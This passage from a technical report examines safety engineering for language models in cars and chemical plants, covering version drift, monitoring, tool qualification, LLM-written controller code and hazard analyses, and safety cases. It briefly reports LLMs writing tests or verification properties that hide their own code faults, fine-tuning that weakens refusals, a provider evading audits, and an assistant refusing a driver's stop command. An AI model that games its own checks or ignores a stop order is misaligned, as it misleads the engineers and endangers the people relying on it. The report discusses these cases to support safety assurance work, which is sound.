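Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave successive models the same instructions and asked them to rate papers submitted to an AI conference. In one sample, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% of the papers acceptable, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, accepted 12%. The share also fell by 52 percentage points on 183 randomly drawn papers. Random variation cannot explain the drop, since rerunning either Opus version on the smaller sample changed the verdict on only one paper. Telling both versions that about 30% of papers are accepted did not close the gap.

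The two versions still ranked another 57 papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. But similar rankings are not enough for a safety measure that depends on a threshold. Suppose the plant adviser rates log entries for urgency from 1 to 4 and alerts the operator at 3 or above. A new model might rank the entries in much the same order but give most of them a 2, and the alerts would almost stop. Guo's conclusion that each version needs its own validated threshold should apply here too, although the size of the shift may not carry over from academic papers.

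An update can also introduce new errors even when it improves average accuracy. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of small open models in which the newer model was 4 to 20 percentage points more accurate on average. On one programming test, the old models had solved 43 to 125 of the problems compared, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. No warning signal, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted such failures across tasks and updates.

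Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear gain, because the old model got some answers wrong that the new one had right. A deployer should therefore keep the safety-critical cases that the old version handled correctly and retest each one after an update, instead of comparing averages.

Further training by the deployer can weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when the training data is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety behaviour in two open models trained on school mathematics, though a smaller one than after training on harmful examples. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones after training on harmless data, but complied with more of the harmful ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes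 the loss to damage to the internal mechanism that leads to a refusal. A carmaker that trains its assistant to obey "stop" could therefore also make it obey an order to reverse towards people.

Such training may also change a company's legal duties. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the EU code, its documentation duties then cover only the modification.

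### Hosted models and weights kept on site

A deployer cannot inspect a model that runs on the developer's servers, and some model names point to whichever version the developer chooses. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

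An identifier for a fixed model version is better but does not guarantee fixed behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier. Yet at the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs and in none of the August runs. One bias roughly halved while another stayed the same, and the model began to refuse two questions about veterinary dilemmas. The researchers suspect the software around the model, such as request routing and safety filters, but could not identify which part had changed.

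*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an experiment with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o showed a strong effect in all eight runs in May and no effect in eight identical runs in June. The researchers infer that the model was updated without notice, though this is a single case.

Deployers can test for such changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that the token probabilities a server reports can reveal as little as one step of further training, but many servers do not report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) explores tests that use fewer tokens, and lists compression and edits to the hidden prompt among the possible changes to a hosted model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise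 unusual test questions and send only those to the original model. A positive result shows that something has changed, but the deployer still has to find out whether the change is dangerous.

| | Hosted by the developer | Weights kept on site |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the version | Depends on the developer's assurances and statistical tests | The deployer compares file hashes |
| Timing of updates | The developer can change the service | The deployer decides |
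| Return to the old version | Possible while the developer still offers it | Possible while the deployer keeps the files and suitable hardware |
| Loss of connection | The model becomes unavailable | No effect |
| Security fixes | Mostly the developer's task | The deployer's task |

Keeping the weights on site is the better choice wherever the output can affect the machine, but the deployer may receive less information about the model. The documentation measures in the EU code do not apply to qualifying open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models.

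### Monitoring in service

A model with fixed weights can still *drift*, meaning that it loses accuracy when conditions move away from those in its training data. For example, a new catalyst can make the plant adviser's proposals worse even if the software hasn't changed. Detecting drift requires a log of each input and output with its time and version number, the passages retrieved, the monitor's verdict, and what the operator and the equipment then did. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the AI under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines. Yang and Wang also link each verdict to the rule and safety goal behind it, and they connect this practice to the operational monitoring in ISO/PAS 8800.

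Accidents are too rare to give early warning, so engineers also watch more frequent events, such as rejected proposals, late answers and sudden changes in the number of refusals. If the monitor normally rejects 20 of 10,000 commands each week and the commands are independent, chance will rarely push the count above about 33, so a week with 40 rejections deserves an investigation. A falling count can also be a bad sign. If operators used to reject one proposal in 50 and now reject one in 1,000, the adviser may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking.

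*Unfamiliar inputs* are another early warning. In the reactor, temperature, feed rate and pressure may each be normal when their combination is not, so software can check whether the combination resembles any that engineers tested. For speech, software can convert a command into numbers that represent its meaning and measure the distance to the nearest tested command. This catches an unknown language more easily than a missing "don't", which may barely change the distance.

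Engineers should set the thresholds for falling back before the system enters service, when nobody is under pressure to keep it running. One unsafe or unfamiliar case can trigger the fallback controller for that case alone. If a weekly count of such cases exceeds its limit, the company should restore the old version or switch the function off everywhere, because the same fault may affect every car or plant that uses the function.

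In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes. Crash reports would not cover a near miss in which the system refused a "stop" command and the driver braked instead. The company should investigate such near misses itself and report them to the upstream developer, whose other customers may have the same problem.

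### When field data invalidate the risk assessment

The original assessment stops being valid when service data contradict a number or an assumption in it. The plant example assumed 0.5 dangerous set-points a year. At that rate, the probability of two or more in the first three months is about 0.7%, compared with about 36% at five a year. Engineers who see two should therefore use the higher rate, which raises the safety function from SIL 1 to SIL 2. They should not wait for a full year of data, because the existing protection may already be too weak.

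The car assistant's rating depends on exposure and controllability. It was rated ASIL B with lane changes allowed only near motorway exits, on the assumption that cars spend 1–10% of their driving time there. If the logged figure is 12%, the rating rises to ASIL C. It also rises to ASIL C if fewer than 90% of drivers manage to stop an unwanted lane change. In either case, the rating rises even if the model makes no more mistakes than before.

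A single event can be enough to reopen the risk assessment. If the adviser and the alarm both fail because of the same sensor, engineers can no longer treat them as independent in the risk calculation. If an operator follows the adviser's answer about bypassing a trip, which is outside its assessed role, the company should withdraw that use until engineers have repeated the hazard analysis, even if the average figures look good.

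## Language models used to design safety systems

Engineers also use language models to write controller code, draft lists of hazards and propose tests. These models never run in the car or the plant, but their mistakes can still affect the machine, because a model may introduce a fault or fail to reveal one.

Suppose an engineer asks an LLM to program a reactor trip that must shut the feed valve if either of two temperature sensors reads above 180 °C. The model instead writes code that shuts the valve only if both do. When the engineer asks it for tests, it writes ones that always raise both readings together. The code passes them all, so the fault stays hidden until one sensor sticks at a low reading while the reactor overheats, and the valve stays open.

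An omission from a hazard list is hard to notice. If a language model drafts the list and leaves out a loss of cooling water, nobody writes a requirement or a test for it. Traceability checks don't reveal the gap, because every test still links to a requirement and every requirement to a listed hazard.

### How the standards classify tools

IEC 61508-3 has rules for *off-line support tools*, meaning development software that cannot influence the safety system while it runs. It uses three classes:

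- *T1* tools produce nothing that contributes to the executable code, even indirectly. A text editor is an example.
- *T2* tools support testing or verification. They can miss a fault but cannot put one into the code. A program that measures test coverage is an example.
- *T3* tools produce output that contributes to the executable code, directly or indirectly. A compiler is an example.

Engineers who use a T2 or T3 tool need documentation of how it behaves, and they must assess how much they rely on the tool and how it could fail. For a T3 tool, they also need evidence that it behaves as documented. This evidence can come from validation, successful use in similar projects, or both. Without it, they must control the failures that the tool's faults could cause in the finished system.

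ISO 26262-8 grades the use of a tool on two scales. *Tool impact* is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. *Tool error detection* is TD1 if the company has high confidence that it will prevent or catch a wrong output, TD2 if its confidence is medium, and TD3 if it is lower. Together, the two grades determine the *tool confidence level* (TCL), which is how much confidence the company needs in the tool itself.

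| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At higher levels, the company must qualify the tool through experience from earlier use, an evaluation of how its developer built it, validation, or development under a safety standard. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 recommends the last two over the others.

The same LLM can fall into different classes, depending on its task and on what engineers do with the result.

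| Use of the LLM | IEC 61508-3 | ISO 26262-8, with little checking | ISO 26262-8, with thorough checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code for a safety controller | T3 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 | TD1 if independent review and tests would catch its errors, so TCL1 |
| Drafts a hazard analysis | Fits poorly | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 | TD2 at best if engineers first make their own list, so TCL2 |
| Suggests extra tests | T2 | TI2 if its tests replace others, so up to TCL3 | TI1 if engineers still run every test they had planned, so TCL1 |

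These grades are judgements, and an assessor could reach different ones. Hazard analysis is the hardest to grade. IEC 61508 gives a requirements tool that generates no code as an example of T1, so a literal reading would give an LLM that drafts a hazard analysis the same grade as a text editor. But if the analysis misses a hazard, the machine can end up with no safety function for it, so a careful company would apply controls at least as strict as those for T3.

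In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that companies should qualify the whole workflow rather than the tool, because tool qualification addresses deterministic correctness and not how engineers react to the output. ISO 26262 already takes part of the workflow into account, since its error detection grade depends on the checks around the tool. In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) similarly grade each use by how independently the model acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

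### Checking the output instead of the model

To qualify an LLM as a code generator, a company would need evidence about every kind of program its engineers might request, and would have to gather that evidence again for each new model. Checking one program is a much smaller task. The program stays the same once the model has written it, so it no longer matters that the model might have written a different one on another run.

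Suppose the reactor trip has ten on/off inputs, such as "sensor A is above 180 °C", and ten on/off values in memory. These have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. A *model checker* is a conventional program that checks every state the code can reach against a stated property. Here the property is that the feed valve is never open when either of two temperature sensors is above its limit. If the code closes the valve only when both sensors are above their limits, the checker finds a state in which one sensor is above its limit and the valve is still open.

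Checking code against a safety property works only if the property is right and the checker examines the real code. In *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems*, Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) use an LLM to extract the sequence of events from a car's braking code. They then check the order of events against fixed rules, for example that the car does not accelerate after detecting a pedestrian. Engineers can easily inspect the rules, but if the LLM omits an event, the check may pass dangerous code.

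Engineers can verify each hazard on a hazard list, but no program can identify the hazards missing from it.

### Controller code that compiles and still fails

Factories and process plants run much of their equipment with programmable logic controllers (PLCs). A PLC repeats a short cycle, called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs on 301 PLC programming tasks, comparing each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. Across four ways of generating the code, 84% of the programs compiled, but only 72% matched the reference on every scan. When the models wrote the code directly, the share that matched fell from 87% on tasks whose reference programs had up to 20 lines to 49% on tasks whose reference programs had more than 80.

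Many of the errors were brief. One program was supposed to shift four stored bits along by one place, but it overwrote the old values before copying them. Its outputs were wrong for two scans, until a reset hid the mistake. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs that the researchers analysed. In a real machine, a command that is wrong for a moment may still start a motor or clear an alarm.

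The researchers raised the pass rate from 74.6% to 83.3% by generating several programs, using compiler messages to repair them, and choosing between them with tests that a model had written separately beforehand.

Coordinating real equipment is harder than matching a reference. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran generated programs in simulated plants, with 100 tasks under 473 sets of conditions. In a typical failure, the program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift, leaving the workpiece behind if the gripper is slow.

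GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. In 65% of the hard motion-control cases that ran, its programs broke a safety rule. GPT-5.5 completed about 63% of all cases and the older GPT-4o about 2%, so success rates from the GPT-4 generation are a poor guide to current models. Models newer than GPT-5.5 will probably do better still.

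Kim and colleagues also tested four published workflows that add compiler feedback, formal verification or other checks to GPT-5.5. None consistently improved the results. On the hard motion-control tasks, GPT-5.5 alone succeeded in 23% of cases and the workflows in 0% to 12.5%, although the researchers had adapted the workflows and limited their computing budgets.

A formal check can lose its value when the LLM that writes a program also writes the properties to be verified, as happened with one of those programs. The program had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, which confirms receipt only after the release. The LLM got this order wrong and wrote code that waited for the confirmation before releasing the workpiece. The properties it wrote contained the same error, so the program passed its checks even though it could never finish the task.

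A company can reduce this risk by having an engineer write the safety properties from the hazard analysis before seeing the code. Using a second LLM is a weaker remedy, because different models often make the same mistakes. Engineers should also check how a published result defines "verified". *SemaPLC* (2026) counts a program as a "verified pass" if it satisfies at least 80% of the properties checked, so a reactor trip program could pass while violating the property that prevents an explosion.

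### Hazard analysis compared with experts

Models from 2026 still rate risk poorly. *SAFARI* compared nine of them with safety engineers on events in which a car produces unwanted drive force. The best model scored 0.261 for the ASIL on a scale from 0 to 1. The score gives each grade equal weight, so a model cannot do well just by choosing the most common grade. Two engineers who independently reviewed the reference answers agreed on about 90% of them.

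The most worrying errors are those that remove protection. With three worked examples in the prompt, the models assigned QM, which requires only ordinary quality management, to 14.9% of the events that experts had graded ASIL A to C. The share rose to 41.0% when the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first.

Models also overestimated risk. In one case, a car was slowing from 40 km/h with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts judged that nearly all drivers could avoid a collision and assigned ASIL B. A model rated the event as hard to control, which raised the rating to ASIL D. A short program with simple rules about speed, distance and road type did better at rating controllability than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

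The models were much better at identifying who could be hurt than at describing the chain of events that leads to harm. *SAFARI* concludes that they generally describe hazards well, but no model scored above 0.2 out of 1 for the chain of events. In one example, a model wrote of a "straight urban road" where the experts had specified a downhill one, and left out the distance to the car ahead. Both details affect whether the driver can stop. The results cover only one kind of malfunction, so other hazards may be easier or harder for the models to describe.

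Most evidence on how well language models perform STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands, comes from older models. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini did not apply systems thinking when they worked alone, and failed to build on their own earlier answers. Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. These error rates are out of date, but it is unclear by how much. *SAFARI* supersedes older results on automotive risk rating, but it did not test STPA, so it does not show how much newer models have improved at that method.

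*From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* describes a tool that first drafts a system description for engineers to review, then uses a library of safety documents to propose hazards. On a small manufacturing example, it produced a better list of hazards than a plain LLM and took less expert effort than traditional workshops, but the list was less complete than one made by experts alone.

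Experts seem to prefer using the model as a second check. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues, 2025), 12 safety and security specialists tried an LLM on a risk assessment for forestry machines. They valued it for finding threats they might have overlooked, but did not trust it to produce a complete assessment. Each specialist tried it for only 10 to 15 minutes, and the model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, is now very old. The study is therefore better evidence of what engineers want from such a tool than of what current models can do.

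### What happens when engineers start from a draft

An LLM works quickly and may identify hazards that people miss, but its draft of a hazard analysis can make the final analysis worse, even if every hazard in it is real. Siddique explains that engineers tend to think within the draft's categories and spend their time checking its entries. They may also doubt a hazard that is missing from the draft, and managers who see a draft produced in minutes may shorten the schedule.

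Suppose engineers working alone would find 80% of the hazards and an LLM would find 50%, and that the two searches are independent. Together they would find 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. Now suppose the engineers read the LLM's draft first, and then find only 40% of the hazards it missed. The total is 50% + 0.4 × 50% = 70%, which is less than the engineers would have found without the LLM. They would have to find 60% of the hazards the LLM missed to get back to 80%.

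These percentages are invented, and Siddique's model also relies partly on estimates. But he cites Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment on 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. Operators who approve set-points have the same tendency to accept a machine's answer.

It is probably safest for engineers to complete their own analysis before they see the model's, and then use the model's to look for gaps in theirs. They can still find hazards they missed, but they save less time. A company that wants to save time with less risk can limit the LLM to formatting and cross-references, as long as this does not change the technical content.

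The people who verify a system should also be independent of those who designed it, an established principle that Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues (2025) describe as "independent eyes" in *Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle*. Two departments that use the same LLM may formally meet this rule while relying on the same misunderstanding. Companies therefore need to record which model and prompt contributed to each document. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* adds that a mix-up of model versions or a tampered system description can distort an analysis without anyone noticing.

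Refusing all help from an LLM also has drawbacks. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) warns of unwarranted rejection as well as over-reliance. If a model finds a real hazard that a workshop missed, it makes no sense to discard the finding because it came from a model.

### The dispute over LLM-written safety arguments

Some developers also want LLMs to write the argument that a system is safe, or to look for weaknesses in it. Graydon and Lehman of NASA surveyed 14 works on the idea in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). Eight included a study of how well the idea works, but Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had demonstrated that it works.

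Some of those studies tested the model's knowledge of the notation for safety arguments, which it could have learned from manuals online. Others asked it to reproduce arguments that people had already written. These examples were small, came from academic papers and were published before the models were trained, so the models may have remembered them. Comparisons between models or prompts can show which output is closest to an example, but not whether any of the outputs would make a real system safer.

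More fundamentally, Graydon and Lehman argue that the hard part of a safety argument is the thinking, so automating the typing saves little effort. They add that supervising a machine's argument is a different task from writing one, and that nobody knows how well people do it. They suggest that a checklist of common weaknesses might help engineers as much as an LLM does.

Work on *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt a safety argument, offers the best evidence in favor of using LLMs to design safety systems. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports that an LLM generated 171 defeaters for a car's cruise control and a particle accelerator's protection system, and that only about 5% were beyond repair. In a separate trial, eight practitioners added about 32% of the model's suggestions to their safety arguments. About 30% of the defeaters came only from the model and about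 23% only from people.

Viger argues that asking an LLM for defeaters is safer than asking it for reassurance, because an invented defeater creates false doubt instead of false confidence. This is largely right for individual defeaters, which an engineer can investigate and dismiss, but less convincing for the whole list. An engineer who has dealt with 50 defeaters from a model may feel that the search is complete, even if the model missed an important one.

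The quality of the suggestions is also hard to measure. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compared two experts' ratings of the same defeaters. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The experts agreed on the ratings of 42 of the 75 explanations of why the cruise-control defeaters mattered, about as often as chance would predict. The researchers propose software that rates defeaters more consistently. But they trained it on cases where the two experts agreed, so it can reproduce those judgements without showing that they were right.

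Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools and so has a commercial interest, replied to the NASA critique. It argues that LLMs can usefully draft safety documents as long as engineers restrict them to verifiable sources. This should reduce invented evidence, but it does not address omissions, because an argument can cite only genuine test reports and still leave out the one test that failed.

An experiment could settle much of this dispute. Researchers could plant known flaws in realistic safety arguments and give the arguments to three groups of engineers, one working unaided, one with a checklist and one with an LLM. They could compare how many flaws each group found and how long each group took to review the arguments.

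## Building the safety case

A *safety case* is an explanation, with supporting evidence, of why a machine is safe enough to use. Hazard analyses, test results and a working monitor provide evidence, but someone has to explain how they fit together and why they are sufficient. The company begins the safety case at the start of development and, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out, maintains it until the machine goes out of service.

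Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators set goals and left operators to show how they met them, because detailed rules could lag behind the technology. This approach should suit LLMs, for which few detailed rules exist. But a safety case can become mere paperwork, and the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft highlighted this risk. Habli and colleagues concede that companies adopt safety cases because the approach seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

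### Claims, evidence and how to draw them

Engineers often draw a safety case in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its symbols.

| Part of the case | Symbol | Example for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, or "goal" | Rectangle | The feed valve closes before the reactor overheats |
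| Argument, or "strategy" | Parallelogram | Consider each way the valve could fail to close |
| Evidence, or "solution" | Circle | Report of a test that timed the valve |
| Context | Rounded box | One named reactor with its present catalyst |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Staff test the valve every year |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the engineers chose a two-second limit |
| Undeveloped claim | Hollow diamond below the rectangle | The valve also closes during a fire |

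Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context. The arrows may not form a loop, so a claim cannot support itself, even indirectly.

The notation makes an argument easier to challenge but does not make it true. Assumptions deserve the most suspicion, because the standard defines them as statements that the writer intentionally leaves unsupported. A company could record "operators check every proposal" as an assumption and base its argument on it, although the experiments on automation bias suggest that the statement is often false.

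### The York argument for a car

Feakins and colleagues drew such an argument for LLM-assisted driving. Their top claim (G0) concerns the LLM-controlled feature within a particular vehicle architecture and a defined domain of use. Below it, they consider one hazardous event, delayed steering (G1), and divide it by cause into misalignment with the driver's intent (G2) and delay (G3).

The misalignment branch follows the carmaker's work in order, from selecting a model to evaluating it and adding guardrails. Feakins and colleagues call the solution for model selection relatively untested and leave three further goals incomplete.

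| Goal | Why it is open | Evidence that could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Model selection (G2.1) | Few tests of the approach exist | The developer's failure data, and results for the carmaker's own commands on the car's computer |
| Evaluation and fine-tuning (G2.6) | The tested models made consistent errors | For a claim of fewer than one dangerous response in 1,000, about 3,000 clean, independent commands after each round of training |
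| Safety monitor (G2.7) | Nobody has specified how it would work | A monitor with its own sensors, developed to the required ASIL, that stops dangerous commands which engineers inject on purpose |
| Delay (G3.1) | Most of the models were too slow | A timer, developed to the same ASIL, that hands over to the fallback controller when the model misses its deadline |

The monitor and the timer are the easiest to complete because they can be conventional software. With the timer, the carmaker has to prove that the car stays safe when the LLM takes longer than half a second to answer, instead of proving that the LLM always answers within that time.

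However, a monitor would not deal with the refused order to stop. If the driver has seen a child behind a parked van and the sensors have not detected the child, the monitor will not flag a car that continues in its lane. The safety case needs a separate claim that the driver's order to stop reaches the brakes without passing through the LLM.

Some of the York evidence also doesn't match the goals it is meant to support. Refusing an order to stop delays braking, but the hazardous event is delayed steering. The researchers discuss transcription errors under delay, although a garbled order may arrive on time and still be wrong. They present the argument as an illustration and say many other hazardous events remain. A carmaker would need to add a branch of the argument for each of those events, and a claim that the listed causes are the only important ones.

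### AMLAS and the missing training records

Three methods could help fill these gaps. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the assurance of a learned component into six stages. Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and together the parts support the claim that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment. The guidance mainly covers supervised learning completed before the machine enters service.

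Identifying a hazard can lead directly to a change in how a model is trained, as an example from medicine shows. Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommended doses of a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. Sudden large changes of dose are dangerous, and the model recommended them in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made them in 3%. The team added a penalty for such changes to the training objective, gave the model the relative change of dose as an input, and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8%.

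A carmaker that buys an LLM cannot do this to the original training, and the AMLAS argument breaks in the middle.

| Stage | If the carmaker trains the model | If it buys a general-purpose LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Traces vehicle hazards to the component | Can do the same |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns them into measurable limits | Can do so for manoeuvres, but only in part for open-ended speech |
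| 3. Data | Specifies and collects the data, and logs its decisions | Can do so only for its own tests and fine-tuning |
| 4. Learning | Chooses the design and the training objective | Inherits the developer's choices |
| 5. Verification | Tests with data hidden from the developers | Can do so, with less certainty that the data stay hidden |
| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model and tests it in the car | Can do the same |

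In Stage 3, Hawkins and colleagues want the data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Their example is a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, for a total of 16,856 combinations. Engineers can look for combinations with no pictures and then explain why the gaps are harmless. They cannot do this for a language model trained on web text, because web text has no such list of dimensions and the developer does not share its records.

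At stage 5, Hawkins and colleagues insist on verification data that is hidden from developers, who could otherwise tune a model to pass the tests. But an LLM's training text may already include published driving tests. If the model runs on the LLM developer's servers, the carmaker also sends its secret test commands there every time it runs a test, and has to rely on a contract that forbids training on them.

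*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error. In this version, stages 3 and 4 may overlap because the reward influences which situations the model explores. The adaptation could help a carmaker that trains its own driving model, but it does not give the carmaker access to another company's records.

### The BIG argument and Assurance 2.0

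The *Balanced, Integrated and Grounded* (BIG) argument allows for a bought-in model. Habli and colleagues link four arguments, about ethics, the whole system, any model built for a specific purpose, and any general-purpose model underneath it. AMLAS supplies the argument about the purpose-built model. For the plant adviser, that argument could cover the retrieved manuals and any fine-tuning, while the upstream developer would have to supply most of the argument about the general-purpose model.

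The developer's part is the weakest. Habli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that safety arguments for general-purpose models were at an early stage and had yet to face independent scrutiny. Those arguments mostly address severe misuse, such as help with weapons. A developer could complete one without testing the model on any reactor readings. The plant company can therefore use the BIG argument to find where evidence is missing, but the argument does not provide that evidence.

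The ethical argument covers who benefits from the adviser and who bears the risk, which functional safety tends to leave out. If the adviser saves the company money while operators and neighbours bear all the added risk, the case fails even if the total risk is tolerable. The argument also includes respect for people's autonomy as a safety matter, because an operator who is afraid to disagree with the adviser provides little oversight.

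In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) concentrate on finding reasons to doubt each claim, called *defeaters*, which some engineers now ask LLMs to suggest. An *undercutting* defeater shows that the evidence is too weak, and a *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Engineers must refute each defeater, change the system or the case to remove it, or record it as a residual doubt that they knowingly accept. Bloomfield and Rushby also want sub-claims to guarantee the claim above them, so the York argument would need evidence that misalignment and delay are the only causes of delayed steering, a claim that the transcription errors would defeat.

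They also ask whether evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure they recommend considering is:

(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c))

P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A result near 1 means the evidence strongly supports the claim, one near 0 means the evidence is weak, and a negative one means the evidence counts against the claim.

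Suppose the claim is that the car assistant responds dangerously once in 10,000 commands, and the alternative is once in 100. The probability of 30 clean tests is 0.997 under the claim and 0.740 under the alternative, so the confirmation measure is only 0.15. With 300 clean tests, the probabilities are 0.970 and 0.049, and the measure rises to 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to such figures. In their example, engineers had validated a test checker on the previous version of a system whose requirements had since changed, and the measure was zero. The same doubt applies to test results from before an LLM update.

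The method does not define when to stop, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that engineers must set their own thresholds. Some count resolved defeaters instead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that would record 18 resolved defeaters out of 20 as 18|20, but the score does not define how much confidence each one adds, and the two that remain could be trivial or fatal to the safety case.

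Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) try to make the search for doubts more systematic in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. The team, from the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, divides the work into requirements, testing and service after release. In each phase, they look for doubts about people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. This makes it harder to forget a whole category, though engineers still have to think of the doubts in each one.

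### Two versions of the plant case

A company can see the difference between trusting an LLM and containing it by writing a safety case for each approach for the same reactor. The top claim is that a wrong set-point from the LLM adviser bursts the reactor less than once in 100,000 years. As before, the alarm fails 1 time in 10 and the relief valve 1 time in 100.

The first version of the safety case takes no credit for the LLM. The original calculation did rely on the LLM, because it assumed 0.5 dangerous set-points a year. The company can avoid this assumption by adding a lock-out, a conventional device that disconnects the LLM after any high-temperature alarm or trip. Only an engineer can reconnect it, and after a second alarm or trip it stays disconnected for the rest of the year. The LLM can then cause at most two overheating events a year, however bad it is.

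Without the feed shut-off, there would be 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002 accidents a year. The shut-off may therefore fail at most 1 time in 200, which requires SIL 2. With the original figure of 0.5 instead of 2, the requirement was SIL 1, so not relying on the model's error rate raises the requirement by one level.

In the second version, the company leaves out the shut-off and relies on the adviser to avoid dangerous set-points. The adviser must then make no more than 0.01 dangerous proposals a year, or about one in every 5.3 million proposals. IEC 61511 does not let engineers assume a rate that low for an ordinary control system, so the company would have to develop the adviser itself to SIL 1.

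| Version | Claim | Evidence needed | Can a company support it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | The adviser causes at most two overheating events a year | Design review of the lock-out, and tests with injected faults | Yes |
| No credit | The shut-off fails at most 1 time in 200 | SIL 2 assessment and regular tests of the sensors and valve | Yes |
| No credit | The adviser cannot disable the other protections | Separate sensors, power and networks, and security tests | Yes, with care |
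| No credit | Operators respond to the alarm without the adviser | A separate display and good results in drills | Only after drills |
| Credit | The adviser makes at most one dangerous proposal in 100 years | About 16 million clean, independent proposals, or 300 years of operation | No |
| Credit | The tests match the real plant | A validated simulator and realistic logs, manuals and faults | In part |
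| Credit | The model's training suits the task | The developer's data records and design choices | No, for a bought-in model |
| Credit | No text can induce a dangerous proposal | A proof, or a complete defence against prompt injection | No |

At ten seconds a proposal, 100 computers could simulate 16 million proposals in less than three weeks. The real obstacle is that nobody could show that the simulated plant contained the right mixture of stuck sensors, misleading shift notes and unusual feeds, or that the tests were independent. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates nuclear safety in Britain, also holds that AI's opacity and missing specifications limit what testing can achieve.

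The first version has defeaters too. Too cold a set-point can slow the reaction and let unreacted feed build up. When the reactor warms again, this feed may react all at once, and closing the feed valve will not remove it. The company therefore needs a conventional lower limit on the set-point and a calculation showing that the relief valve can handle the largest possible build-up. Engineers can answer this doubt with chemistry and ordinary equipment, without knowing anything about the LLM's weights.

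### Whether an LLM can earn credit

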